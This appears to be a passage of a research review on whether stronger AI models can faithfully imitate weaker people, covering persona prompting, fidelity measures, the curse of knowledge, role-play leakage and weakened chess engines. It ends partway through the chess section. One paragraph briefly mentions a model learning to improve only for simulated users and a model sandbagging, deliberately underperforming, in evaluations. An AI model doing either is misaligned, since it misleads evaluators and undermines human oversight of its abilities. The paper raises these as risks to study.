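# Can stronger models faithfully simulate weaker agents and less knowledgeable people?

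## What does it mean to simulate someone who knows less?

In artificial intelligence research, simulating a person means having a program produce the answers, moves or remarks that the person would have produced. Large language models, which learn from huge bodies of text to predict what comes next, have made this cheap. Researchers now use them in place of pupils, survey respondents, customers and the people who rate the output of other AI systems. Many of those people know less than the model or reason less well. The *target* is the weaker person or agent the model is meant to imitate, and *fidelity* is how closely the imitation matches the target.

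In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) gave six language models a reading test consisting of a Norwegian text and a question about it. They told the models to answer as a typical fifth-grader aged ten or eleven, who "may not always answer correctly". Telling a model in words whom to imitate, without further training, is called *persona prompting*. The models got between 95.6% and 98.5% of their questions right, while the real pupils in the comparison group got 68.7% of theirs right.

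This failure seems strange, since anyone who can find the right answer should be able to avoid giving it. Alan Turing (1950) made this point about arithmetic. An interrogator might hope to unmask a machine by its "deadly accuracy", but the machine could make mistakes on purpose. Turing added that a fault could still show in a poor choice of what sort of mistake to make.

The simulator has to suppress what it knows and also produce the errors that the target makes. The second task is harder, because knowing the right answer is little help in predicting errors. On a question with four options, it rules out only one. Predicting which of the other three a ten-year-old picks, and how often, requires knowledge of ten-year-olds.

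*Imperfectly Imperfect* (Weatherhead, Belbasis and colleagues, 2026) uses puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. One asks for the volume of dirt in a hole measuring three feet each way. Many people multiply and say 27, but a hole has no dirt in it. If a simulated careless reasoner says 14, that answer is wrong but no more lifelike than the correct one. In the four runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, every simulated person scored full marks on these puzzles, including those described as being in the least reflective fifth of the population.

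On suppression, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* that a model cannot "unknow" a method it learned in training, so expert habits still shape what it writes in a novice's voice. They call this the competence paradox. Their paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, and a more capable model has presumably also read more novices' mistakes, which could help it imitate them. The evidence on whether more capable models imitate novices better is mixed. In Balog and Bakken's test, the newer and larger models from OpenAI and Google matched the pupils less closely than the same companies' small ones did. But Weatherhead and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 5 did give the tempting wrong answers, in a pattern closer to people's than that of any other model they ran in full.

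### Five levels of fidelity

"Faithful" can mean, from least to most strict, that an imitation matches the target's average score, the spread of scores across a population, the questions each person misses, the way beliefs change during an interaction, or the target's internal knowledge.

Most published work uses only the more lenient tests. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) reviewed 52 empirical papers that use language models as stand-ins for people. Thirty-five checked only whether the average answer to each question matched the human average, 11 also looked at the spread of answers, and six compared predictions with individual people's answers.

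A simulation can match people on average and still misrepresent how much they vary. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe a game in which players choose a number. GPT-4 reproduced the popular human choices of 33, 50 and 66 but hardly ever gave the scattered numbers in between. They call this the "average persona". Simulations can also produce too many extreme scores. On an established set of puzzles, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the tempting wrong answer almost exactly as often as people do. But in that run, and in two others with different models that made such errors, about half or more of the simulated people scored full marks, compared with fewer than one in ten real people. Most of the other simulated people scored 0 or 1 out of 4.

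Matching the spread of scores is not enough to show that a simulation is faithful. Balog and Bakken compared distributions of pupils' scores using a measure on which 0 means identical. The value was 0.006 for a second group of real pupils, 0.518 for random guessing, and 0.634 to 0.773 for the six models. Random guessing came closer to the pupils' distribution than any of the models, even though it is not a good imitation of a child reading.

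A simulator can match a target's score without missing the same items. Suppose a pupil answers ten questions and misses only the three hardest. One simulator answers all ten correctly. Another misses three questions picked at random. Each of its errors has a three in ten chance of being on a question the pupil missed, so on average it shares only 0.9 errors with the pupil, and it has a 1 in 120 chance of missing exactly the same three. A third simulator misses the three hardest questions, so it matches both the pupil's score and the pupil's errors.

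| Simulator | Score | Errors shared with the pupil | Questions where both are right or both wrong | Error consistency (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Fails three at random | 7 | 0.9 on average | 5.8 on average | 0 on average |
| Fails the three hardest | 7 | 3 | 10 | 1 |

The simulator that never errs agrees with the pupil on more questions than the one with the correct score. Anyone who measures fidelity by counting agreements will therefore prefer the know-all. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, correct for this with a statistic they call error consistency. If two test-takers have accuracies p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of questions on which they agree by chance is

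c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

With both at 0.7 that makes 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The statistic then asks how much of the remaining room the observed agreement c_obs fills:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

The random failer's average agreement is 0.58, so its κ averages zero. The always-right simulator's κ is also zero, but only because it made no errors to compare. The method works only for test-takers who are neither perfect nor guessing.

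A real simulator should not have to reach a κ of 1, because people do not reach it with each other. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) reports that pairs of human observers averaged 0.489 in a visual grouping task, and individual pairs ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. Missing the same questions as the pupil is also not quite enough, because the pupil gave a particular wrong answer to each, and κ does not measure whether the simulator gave the same one.

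In principle, a simulator that meets a stricter level also meets the more lenient ones. If it gets every pupil's errors right, it must get the spread and the average right too. In practice, improving a simulator at one level can make it worse at another. Ahn and colleagues examined a version of GPT-4.1 that other researchers had trained further on survey participants' earlier answers. After this training, the typical spread of its predictions rose from 63% of the human spread to 93%. But it got worse at predicting how a particular person departs from the average on a particular question, and the part of the variation it captured there fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71.

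After a teacher explains question eight, the pupil may understand it and still miss nine and ten, or may nod and forget. A simulator that matched the pupil's original answers but suddenly gets all three right after the explanation has failed to simulate how the pupil learns. Yuan and colleagues describe such jumps from novice to expert as common when a prompt is the only control. A related fault is competence leakage, in which a simulated learner's replies show knowledge the learner should lack. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026) studies this in simulated young children. To measure changes in knowledge, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, trained a separate model to estimate a pupil's mastery of each skill from the conversation so far. They then compared how that estimate changed after a simulated reply with how it changed after the real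 one.

A simulator that answers like a less knowledgeable person may be ignorant or only acting, and its answers alone cannot show which. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting procedures that always return the same list but work differently inside. Shared errors are necessary for a shared strategy but do not prove one. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) accordingly asks for the strongest evidence when researchers claim that a model shares people's mental mechanisms, including experiments on the model's internals as well as matching data.

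### Four routes to a weaker imitation

The cheapest route is to instruct the model, and how well this works depends partly on the kind of model. A *base model* has learned only to continue text. A *post-trained model* is the same model after further training to be a helpful assistant, and it is what people meet in a chat product. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, think post-training is at the root of many poor simulations. Let c be a conversation so far, u the next remark, and z everything unstated about the speaker, such as mood, beliefs and goals. The probability of the remark is then an average over possible speakers:

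p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz.

A base model learns from millions of authors and approximates the mixture of their voices. Post-training narrows that mixture to one assistant's voice, which stays the same whatever the context suggests about the speaker.

Kang and colleagues compared seven models before and after post-training. In one dialogue, a traveller with a private list of wishes is asked, "Hi, how are you doing today?" The human and the base model both said they were fine. The post-trained model said it was good and immediately asked for places that were COVID-friendly and had outdoor seating. Across the travel dialogues, post-trained simulators expressed 2.8 to 6.6 wishes per remark, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2 for base models. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 24 billion parameters. A model can also sound like a person without knowing as little as one.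 Kang and colleagues concede that base models struggle to "unknow" things too, although they reproduce many typical human errors, at lower rates than people.

A researcher with records of the target can instead train on them. Scarlatos and colleagues used about 1,900 online conversations between maths tutors and middle-school pupils. When the real pupil had made an error, models trained on such conversations made the same error in 5 to 8% of cases, compared with 1 to 3% for models given ordinary prompts. However, the prompted models were slightly better at matching whether the pupil's reply was right or wrong. As the ten-question example suggests, this may be because a simulator that is usually right matches the pupil whenever the pupil is right. Where no records exist, developers can invent the errors. *PS²* (2026) trains a deliberately weak student model on generated conceptual and procedural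 mistakes, without any real pupils' answers. That makes the model worse in a controlled way, but its realism depends on whoever specified the mistakes.

Another option is to leave the model unchanged and withhold information from its input. Balog and Bakken built a two-step reader that first extracts a limited number of statements from the text, to imitate a child's limited working memory, and then has the model answer from those statements alone. This brought the simulated scores closer to the pupils'. The method suits a reading test, where most of the information needed is in the text, but withholding text doesn't remove vocabulary or arithmetic stored in the model's weights. To limit that kind of knowledge, Kang and colleagues are exploring a supervisor model that would estimate how likely a person of a given background is to know a fact and let the simulator use it only with that probability.

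The last route is to use a model that never learned the material. Turing proposed building a "child machine" and educating it, though his goal was an adult mind. Educational researchers later built learner programs such as SimStudent, which learn explicit rules from interaction and so lack any rule they have not yet learned. This is the only one of the four routes in which the ignorance is real, so it is the natural candidate when the model's internal knowledge has to match the target's. Such programs need a great deal of hand-built structure, as Yuan and colleagues note, and they scale poorly to open-ended subjects and conversation.

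### Who needs which level

When trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils, how the pupil changes over the conversation matters most. Yuan and colleagues warn of a "pedagogical placebo", where a pupil might master fractions after one hint and the trainee learns that hints are enough. The pupil's manner also matters. *StudentSim* (2026) reviews research with teachers that found simulated students too attentive, emotionally flat and too sophisticated in their language.

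A test designer who wants to know how hard a new question is before any child has seen it needs simulated students who tend to get the same questions right and wrong as real children, with a realistic spread of ability. The simulation doesn't need to include learning or personality. If it matched the children's average score but made errors at random, every question would look equally hard.

Product designers can often use a less faithful simulation. Balog and Zhai (2025), in *User Simulation in the Era of Generative AI*, point out that a simulator need not be perfect to be useful. They cite search engine evaluation, where the standard test collections have incomplete judgments of which results are relevant but still tend to rank competing engines in much the same order as complete judgments would. A simulated user that is wrong on average may likewise pick the better of two designs, provided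 its error does not favour one of them. This condition fails for products meant to explain things, because a simulated user who already understands will be happy with any explanation. *KnowSim* (2026) therefore tests AI assistants with simulated users whose knowledge grows during the conversation.

For social scientists, what counts as a faithful simulation depends on the study's claim. Wu and colleagues accept that a study of averages may need little variety, while one about how opinions spread or markets move needs people who differ. Fewer than half of the 21 simulation studies they reviewed checked how much the simulated people varied, and most of those that did found less variation than in real populations. Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Societies Benchmark*, a framework from a company of that name, give the example of an electricity supplier that wants to know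 whether a cheap night tariff will move car charging to the small hours. A simulated survey might estimate average willingness to switch correctly but fail to separate the effect of price from that of having a charger at home, so the supplier would expect the wrong customers to change when they charge.

People who train and evaluate AI systems have the most demanding uses for simulation. Simulated users and raters supply feedback at a scale no human panel could, but if their errors differ from human errors, the system under training adapts to the simulations instead of to people. Kang and colleagues raise a worse possibility, that a model able to tell simulated users from real ones could learn to improve only for the simulated ones. Evaluators also face the reverse of the teacher's problem. They may need to know whether a model that scores like a weak one is weak or is sandbagging (deliberately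 performing below its ability), and for that they have to establish what the model knows.

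## What is the curse of knowledge, and do language models have it?

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of setting aside what one knows when predicting or acting for someone who does not know it. Psychologists and economists measured it in people decades before language models were used to simulate novices. A simulator with this bias would give its target too much knowledge, but to simulate people who have the bias accurately, it would need to reproduce the bias in their judgments of others.

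### The bias in people

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), Fischhoff gave students in Israel a 150-word account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. Four other groups did the same after reading an added final sentence that gave the outcome, a different one for each group. Among English-speaking students, those told that the British had won put the chance of a British victory at 57%, compared with 34% for those told no outcome. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons, using the war, a near-riot in Atlanta and two psychotherapy cases. In every one, students who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than those who were not, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

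Learning how a war ended can be a good reason to revise one's view of it, so this result alone does not show the curse of knowledge. Fischhoff therefore told new participants the ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. They still rated the reported outcome 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, participants who knew the ending had to answer as other students had answered without knowing it, which is also a simulator's task. They rated the outcome 8.7 points too high. Neither figure was significantly smaller than the original 10.8, so telling people to ignore the ending made very little difference.

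Attempts to repeat the study have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists three. Chen and colleagues (2021) repeated the second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect, with an average *d* (the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers) of 0.60. The catalogue records the other two, from 2024 and 2025, as failures.

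The name came from economics. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, credit Robin Hogarth with suggesting it. They wanted to know whether the bias survives when people have money at stake, learn from their mistakes or trade against each other. Let X be the quantity in question, I₀ what the uninformed person knows, and I₁ the same information plus something extra. The informed person's guess at the uninformed person's forecast is then

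E[E(X | I₀) | I₁] = w · E(X | I₁) + (1 − w) · E(X | I₀).

If w is 0, there is no bias and the guess equals the uninformed forecast. If w is 1, the informed person assumes everyone knows what he knows. Suppose uninformed investors expect a company to earn $2.00 a share and it actually earns $3.00. Someone who knows the true figure and guesses that the investors expected $2.30 has a w of 0.3.

In the experiment, 51 business students predicted the 1980 earnings of eight real companies from an investors' report. Other students then saw the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. In two groups of nine, they traded an asset whose dividend was the first group's average prediction, so the true earnings had no bearing on its value. Prices still settled between the first group's prediction and the true figure. Another 32 students were paid to make the same judgments alone, and 13 of them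 learned the right answer after every guess, but this feedback did not reduce the bias. Trading roughly halved it, partly because the less biased traders were slightly more active, although the difference was statistically significant for only three of the eight companies. People who had not seen the true earnings showed no consistent error in either direction when they guessed the first group's average, so the extra knowledge probably caused the bias.

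In the best-known demonstration, from 1990, Stanford graduate student Elizabeth Newton had some participants tap out well-known songs with their fingers while others tried to name them. According to the encyclopaedia article *Curse of knowledge*, the tappers always overestimated how many songs the listeners would recognise. The tappers presumably heard the tune in their heads, while the listeners heard only the taps.

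Teachers and trainers have a version of the tapper's problem. In *The curse of expertise*, Hinds (1999) examined how expertise affects predictions of novices' performance and whether debiasing methods help. Tullis (2023) cites that study among others from medicine, law, education, business and politics, and describes the bias as robust and widespread.

Birch and Bloom's *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs* (2007) describes an experiment that researchers later gave to language models. In it, a girl called Vicki puts her violin in a blue container and leaves the room. Her sister Denise moves the violin to another container and then rearranges all four, so that the red one stands where the blue one had been. Participants estimated the chance that Vicki would look first in each container. One group knew the violin was now in the red container, one knew it was in the purple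 one, and one knew only that Denise had moved it.

People who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container 34%, while people who did not know where it was gave it 23%. For the blue container, where Vicki believes the violin is, the figures were 59% and 71%. Knowing that the violin was in the purple container made no significant difference. Birch and Bloom concluded that private knowledge of where an object is misleads adults when the other person might plausibly look there.

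That result has not held up well. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran the task seven times with a total of 3,074 people. They estimated the effect of knowing the violin's location at *d* = 0.20, or four or five percentage points, compared with *d* = 0.47, or 11 points, in the original. With about 50 people per group, the original study had roughly a 17% chance of detecting an effect that small. By the standard they adopted, the original result failed to replicate, although the combined effect was in the same direction.

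One of the seven experiments also raises doubts about what the task measures. People gave the red container 33% when they knew that the violin was in it, 31% when they knew that it was in the purple one, and 29% when the story had Denise rearrange the containers without mentioning the violin. People who knew that the violin had been moved, but not to which container, gave the red one 22%. Knowing that the violin was in the red container cannot explain why the purple and rearrangement groups also rated it higher than that. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt suggest that people may struggle to keep several versions of the scene in mind, or may attend more closely to Vicki's view when the story draws attention to a competing one.

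### Why knowing gets in the way

Fischhoff considered several explanations. Under anchoring, people start by treating the known outcome as if it had been certain, then look for reasons to lower their estimate of its likelihood, and stop too soon. Under availability, people judge how likely something was by how easily it comes to mind, and once they know the outcome they find it hard to imagine any other. The first explanation suggests that people should adjust their estimates further, and the second that they should try to imagine other outcomes.

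A third explanation is that people absorb the outcome into their whole understanding of the event, and then have no earlier understanding to return to. Fischhoff thought this best explained why people are so unaware of the bias. In his first experiment, participants rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses averaged 5.8 among students who had read of a British victory, 4.1 among those who had read of a Gurkha victory and 4.3 among those who had read no ending. When other students were told to ignore the ending, their relevance ratings still depended on which ending they had read.

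Camerer and colleagues describe how this might work with Diamond Shamrock, one of the companies in their study. It earned $3.37 a share in 1979 and $3.66 in 1980. The investors' report mentioned that an acquisition had cut 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share and should matter less in 1980. To a reader who knows the 1980 figure, that remark looks like the obvious clue, and he can easily assume that everyone else spotted it too. Adjusting further from an anchor wouldn't help this reader much, because the error is already in how he reads the report.

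Birch and Bloom (2003), in *Children Are Cursed*, tested three- to five-year-olds and found that they misjudged another person's knowledge only when they knew more than that person. If the children had assumed that everyone was like them, they should also have underestimated people who knew more than they did. *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* discusses an experiment in which two-and-a-half-year-olds could indicate where a girl would look for her apple, as long as nobody had told them where it now was. Once they knew, they tended to point to its real location. They may have thought that the girl knew it too, or they may have understood her mistake but been unable to stop themselves pointing at the apple. Language models' errors are ambiguous in a very similar way.

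### Asking a model what someone believes

Nutchanon Yongsatianchot gave the violin task to three OpenAI models in a paper in *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026). The experiment ran 1,350 trials with varied names, objects and colours, and tested GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort alongside the older GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. GPT-5 gave the blue container close to 100% and the red one 0% in every condition, so information about the violin's real location had no effect on its answers.

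The older models made different mistakes from people. GPT-4o-mini gave the blue container only 12 to 35% and spread the rest over the other containers, as if the question had been where the violin might be. GPT-4o gave blue 43% when the story did not reveal the new location and about 77% when it did, so extra knowledge helped it, the reverse of the human pattern.

GPT-5's answer is right if Vicki is perfectly sensible, but it is a bad imitation of the people who took the test. Most of the difference between its answer and theirs has little to do with the curse of knowledge. In Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt's experiments, even people who did not know where the violin was assigned the red container a probability between 17% and 28%. They seem to allow that Vicki might go to the old spot, get confused, or just look around, while GPT-5 did not allow for any of these possibilities.

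Yongsatianchot also asked the models to predict the average human participant's answer, which is closer to simulating a participant. GPT-5 predicted 80 to 85% for the blue container, roughly halfway between its own answer and the 59 to 71% that Birch and Bloom's participants gave. In 15 to 21% of its reasoning texts, it mentioned that participants' own knowledge might affect their answers. In 46 to 62%, it cited research findings, such as studies in which 80 to 90% of people choose the original container, but those studies usually had two containers instead of four.

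Those citations also suggest that GPT-5's training data included a good deal about such tests. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) warn in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* that developers may keep training commercial models on published test items, which would improve the answers without changing the underlying computation. The task about Vicki was published in 2007, so a correct answer to it is weak evidence about what GPT-5 would do in an unfamiliar situation.

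Models' own interests can also bias what they infer about someone else's mind. In *Mind or Message?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two families of models negotiate over five issues, each side with a private table showing how much it valued each one. They then gave the finished transcripts to a model acting as an outside reader, with a private table of its own, and asked what one negotiator cared about most. The reader was right 66.6% of the time when its table matched that negotiator's, but 51.6% of the time when its interests were the opposite, even though the transcripts were the same. This bias concerns preferences rather than knowledge, but it is egocentric in the same way. It may not appear in the violin task because the story states everything needed to work out Vicki's belief, whereas a negotiator's priorities have to be inferred from hints.

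### Speaking as someone who does not know

*The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) studies models that speak as characters in games and simulations. These games and simulations usually keep a record of the scene, including who can hear whom and which languages each character understands, and pass all of it to the model, so the model has information that its character lacks.

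In one of the 480 scenes, the character is Mira Sen, a volunteer in an invented coastal district. In the record, Alex says that the glove is in the church, and a label marks his remark as inaudible to Mira. A companion asks her what she has found out about the item and its location. The model Qwen3.5-9B, playing Mira, replied that she had heard Alex mention the glove in the church, though he wasn't speaking to her directly.

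A model might name the right place by luck, especially when there are few likely hiding places. To allow for this, Zhang gave every scene a twin that differs only in the hidden fact. In Mira's twin scene, Alex says that the broom is in the stairwell. Each reply gains a point for naming its own scene's object or place and loses a point for naming the twin's. Zhang calls the average score net use and reports it in percentage points. A model that ignores Alex and always guesses the church gains a point in the original scene and loses one in the twin, so its net use is zero. Net use is 100% if the model repeats what Alex said in both scenes. Qwen3.5-9B did repeat it, and in the twin scene its Mira had heard about the broom in the stairwell. As a check, Zhang also replaced the speech with noise of the same form, and the replies then named the hidden fact 0.3% of the time.

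The first study used characters from a role-playing game and 11 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Net use was 66.7 points when the hidden speech was in a language missing from the character's list, and 72.2 points when it was in English but labeled as inaudible to the character. Every model scored at least 45 in both conditions. One character, played by Gemma-4-31B, dismissed speech it could not have heard as "Some drunken rambling about losing a glove in a sewer".

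Models used the secret even when the companion did not ask for it. Net use was still 52.7 points when the companion asked only whether the character had caught what was said, and 50.1 when the companion asked what to do next. In a second study, with a different prompt format and original characters, models also leaked hidden actions (60.6 points) and other people's private messages (72.0). Four models also had their characters choose between two places to search. The characters chose a place 49 to 63 points more often when the hidden fact named it than when the fact named the other place, so the leak affects what a simulated person does as well as what it says.

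Most of these models correctly identified what their characters could perceive. In separate runs, Zhang showed them the same scene and asked, out of character, whether the character could hear and understand the speech. For foreign speech, ten of the 11 models answered correctly in 87 to 100% of scenes. In the scenes where the model had answered correctly, net use was 68.4 points, about the same as before. For unheard speech, nine models answered correctly in at least 87% of scenes, but Phi-4 and Nemotron-3-Nano did so in only 34% and 54%, so some of these two models' leaking comes from misreading the label.

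In both families where Zhang compared sizes, the leak at first grew with model size. With foreign speech, it rose from 13.9 points in the smallest Qwen3.5 model (0.8 billion parameters) to 82.7 in the one with 9 billion, and from 12.8 in the smallest Gemma-4 model to 69.7 in the one with 12 billion. Very small models may leak less partly because they are worse at using anything in their input. In the 31-billion-parameter Gemma-4 model, however, the leak was only 45.7 points, and it fell to 3.1 when the speech was explicitly labeled as not understood by the character.

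Zhang also tested six proprietary models and a large open-weight one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using only the question about what was said. The open-weight averages below are for the same question, which produces more leaks than the other questions. The last two columns come from an experiment on prompt format. It started with the second study's prompts for unheard speech, then brought in four features of the first study's prompts: the general instructions, the character description, the layout of the scene record and the wording of the question.

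| Model | Foreign speech | Unheard speech | Second format, unheard speech | Same, with four features swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.6 | 9.0 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26.0 | 8.0 | 0.5 | 13.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 71.2 | 78.3 | 6.2 | 67.2 |
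| Average of 11 open-weight models | 82 | 87 | 64 | 97 |

Five of the six proprietary models rarely leaked in the first study. These five passed the speech on in about 99% of replies when the character could hear and understand it, so they weren't avoiding leaks by keeping their characters silent. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5.5, whose leak of foreign speech fell from 26 points to 3 when Zhang raised its reasoning effort from low to high. So a language model can play an ignorant character properly, at least in short scenes with one hidden fact.

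For some models, though, this depends on details that should not matter. Gemma-4-31B did not leak unheard speech in the second format, but changing only the layout of the scene record raised its leakage to 62 points. The layout made much less difference for Qwen3.8-27B, but changing only the character description raised its leakage from 9 to 68 points. Both effects reappeared in 96 new scenes. A developer who tested either model only in its low-leakage format would have concluded that it could withhold what a character had not heard. Gemini 3.1 Pro did not leak when Zhang changed only the layout or only the description, but its leakage reached 21 points when all four features changed together.

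### How both results can hold

GPT-5 and Zhang's models did different tasks. In the violin task, the model has to state a character's belief, which it can do by working through who saw what. In the role-play, the model has to write a line of dialogue. To keep Mira ignorant, it has to work out what she knows without being asked, and then keep the line consistent with that. A model can be good at this reasoning and still not apply it when it writes dialogue.

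The best evidence for this is that Zhang gave the same models both tasks on the same scenes, and most of them answered the question about the character correctly but still leaked. Sometimes both happen in a single reply, as when a character brings up an envelope, complains that it can't understand a word, then mentions a parking lot. Hu and colleagues cite similar, earlier work from 2023, in which GPT-4 and PaLM 2 could track what characters believed but struggled to turn those beliefs into actions.

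A prompt that makes the model take the missing step also helps. When Zhang had models list what the character could perceive and understand, then answer from that list, net use fell by 64.7% on average. Models that wrote accurate lists hardly leaked. Others put the hidden fact on the list, as GLM-4.7-Flash did 91% of the time for foreign speech.

Zhang suggests that the habit comes from fiction. Novelists translate foreign speech for the reader and report what characters failed to notice, so a model trained on many novels would learn to continue a scene using all the facts. If so, models playing a character are writing as its author. Zhang tested this by telling models to write the character's line as the scene's author. Leakage was 76 points for foreign speech and 81 for unheard speech, compared with 82 and 87 in role-play. The similar results fit the explanation but do not prove it, since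 the study did not examine the models' internal workings.

Zhang did not test GPT-5, so none of this shows that it would leak, and the later GPT-6 Sol scored almost zero throughout. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is a better example of the split in a strong model. It correctly answered 96.5% of the questions about what characters could perceive, but still leaked 26 points of foreign speech at low reasoning effort.

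Zhang describes the leak as the same curse that psychologists find in people, but the two are only loosely alike. Fischhoff's students got the estimate wrong by about nine points and did not realise it. Camerer and colleagues found that the prices traders paid stayed close to their judgments. Zhang's models mostly judge correctly, but their actions don't reflect those judgments. This is more like the child who may understand the girl's mistake but points at the apple anyway. Quizzing a model about what a person knows is therefore a poor test of whether it can play that person.

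### Keeping the fact out of the input

Hiding the secret fact from the model worked best in Zhang's experiments. Software checks the record of what each character can perceive and replaces everything else with whatever the character could still observe. If Alex hides something out of sight, the model reads only that Alex appears to put something away. Zhang calls this a character view. Across the 11 open-weight models, it cut average net use from 60.7 points to zero, and characters passed on what they were allowed to know as often as before.

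The replacement text matters too. In a test on four models, deleting the whole event also stopped the leak, but it removed what the character should still know, such as having watched Alex put something away. Characters mentioned the part they could have seen in only 32% of replies, compared with 100% under the character view.

Leaving the filtering to the model was less reliable. In a comparison of methods on six models, asking the model to remove what the character could not access nearly stopped leaks of private messages, but characters also passed on 41 points less of the messages they were entitled to read. With the same method, net use of unheard speech was still 48 points. Letting models reason at length before replying made almost no difference on average for foreign speech, although it greatly helped Qwen3.8-27B with unheard speech.

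The character view needs an accurate record of who knows what, which a game engine has and a transcript of a real conversation usually lacks. It also works only on facts in the input, so it cannot remove what a model learned in training. Balog and Bakken's two-step reader has the same limitation.

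## How closely can chess programs play like weaker humans?

A chess beginner sees the same board as a grandmaster, so hiding facts from a model cannot make it play like a beginner. The model has to choose the moves a beginner would choose, even when it could find better ones.

Chess is the cleanest test of how well programs can imitate weaker humans. Programs have been clearly stronger than every human since about 2005, so lack of ability need not limit an imitator. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) point out in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* that a good test also needs a detailed record of people's decisions and a wide range of measured skill, and that online chess has both. By 2020, people had played more than a billion games on Lichess, a free website that publishes them. The records show each position, the move, the time left on the clock and both players' ratings. A strong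 engine can also grade the errors by estimating how much each move reduced the player's chance of winning.

An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, and the difference between two ratings predicts how a match will go. If a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0, player A's expected score per game against player B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400)).

Two players with equal ratings are each expected to score 50%. A player rated 100 points above the opponent is expected to score 64%, rising to 76% at 200 points and 91% at 400. Only the difference between ratings matters, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. A rating is therefore meaningful only within a group of players who have played one another.

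### Making a strong engine err on purpose

Stockfish is a free engine far stronger than any human, with a skill setting that goes up to 20. At lower settings, it still looks for good moves, but then it adds an amount to the score of each of several candidates and plays the move with the highest total. This rule appears in a bug fix reproduced in *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026), a page from Next Chess Move, a site that tests new versions of Stockfish. Part of the added amount is random, and its size grows as the skill level falls, according to *Mixture of Masters* by Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues (2026).

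Suppose three candidate moves score 60, 40 and −30 hundredths of a pawn, and Stockfish adds pushes of 10, 25 and 110. The totals are 70, 65 and 80, so Stockfish plays the worst of the three.

Stockfish's skill levels control strength well. In test matches of 10,000 fast games, described in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190701-1207* (2019), level 11 was 144 Elo points stronger than level 10, which means it scored about 70%. Stockfish can also play at level 10.5, with a strength in between, by switching at random between levels 10 and 11.

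But a random number carries no information about which mistakes people make. After a game against a different program, one player rated 1139 complained that weakened Stockfish makes bizarre and even catastrophic moves. The player wrote that a novice might miss a fork (one piece attacking two at once) but "would never give up their queen for no reason".

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured the problem for another common handicap, limiting how far ahead the engine looks. They tested 15 versions of Stockfish, looking from one to 15 half-moves ahead, on positions from real games. They measured *move-matching accuracy*, the share of positions in which a program predicts the move the human played. The versions scored between 33% and 41%, and all of them predicted strong players better than weak ones. Even for weak players, the best predictor was about the strongest version available. These versions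 had no random pushes, so the evidence that the pushes produce inhuman errors comes mostly from players' reports.

Users can also set Stockfish to a particular Elo rating, which the engine converts into a skill level, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20190714-1247* (2019). That rating can be wrong for human opponents. In *elo ratings in stockfish*, a 2021 forum thread, Kaufman notes that the ratings are based on a list of engines that play each other, and that such lists exaggerate differences in human terms. If so, the 2500 and 1500 settings are less than 1,000 human points apart. If the 2500 setting is accurate, the 1500 setting would then be too strong for a person rated 1500. Kaufman asked whether players had noticed this, but nobody in the thread supplied measurements.

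According to the Stockfish project's FAQ, a rating also depends on the time limit and the pool of opponents. Playing too few games can also make it inaccurate. Acher and Jézéquel (2026), in *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?*, had AI agents write chess engines and estimate their strength. The estimates were typically 200 to 1,100 points too high because the agents had played too few test games, and at too fast a pace.

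### Training on weak players' games

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's alternative, Maia, borrows its design from AlphaZero, an engine that learned by playing against itself, but Maia learned from human games sorted by rating. They trained nine networks. The first learned from 12 million games between players rated 1100 to 1199, the second from games between players rated 1200 to 1299, and so on up to the 1900s. Each network learned to predict the next human move without searching through possible continuations.

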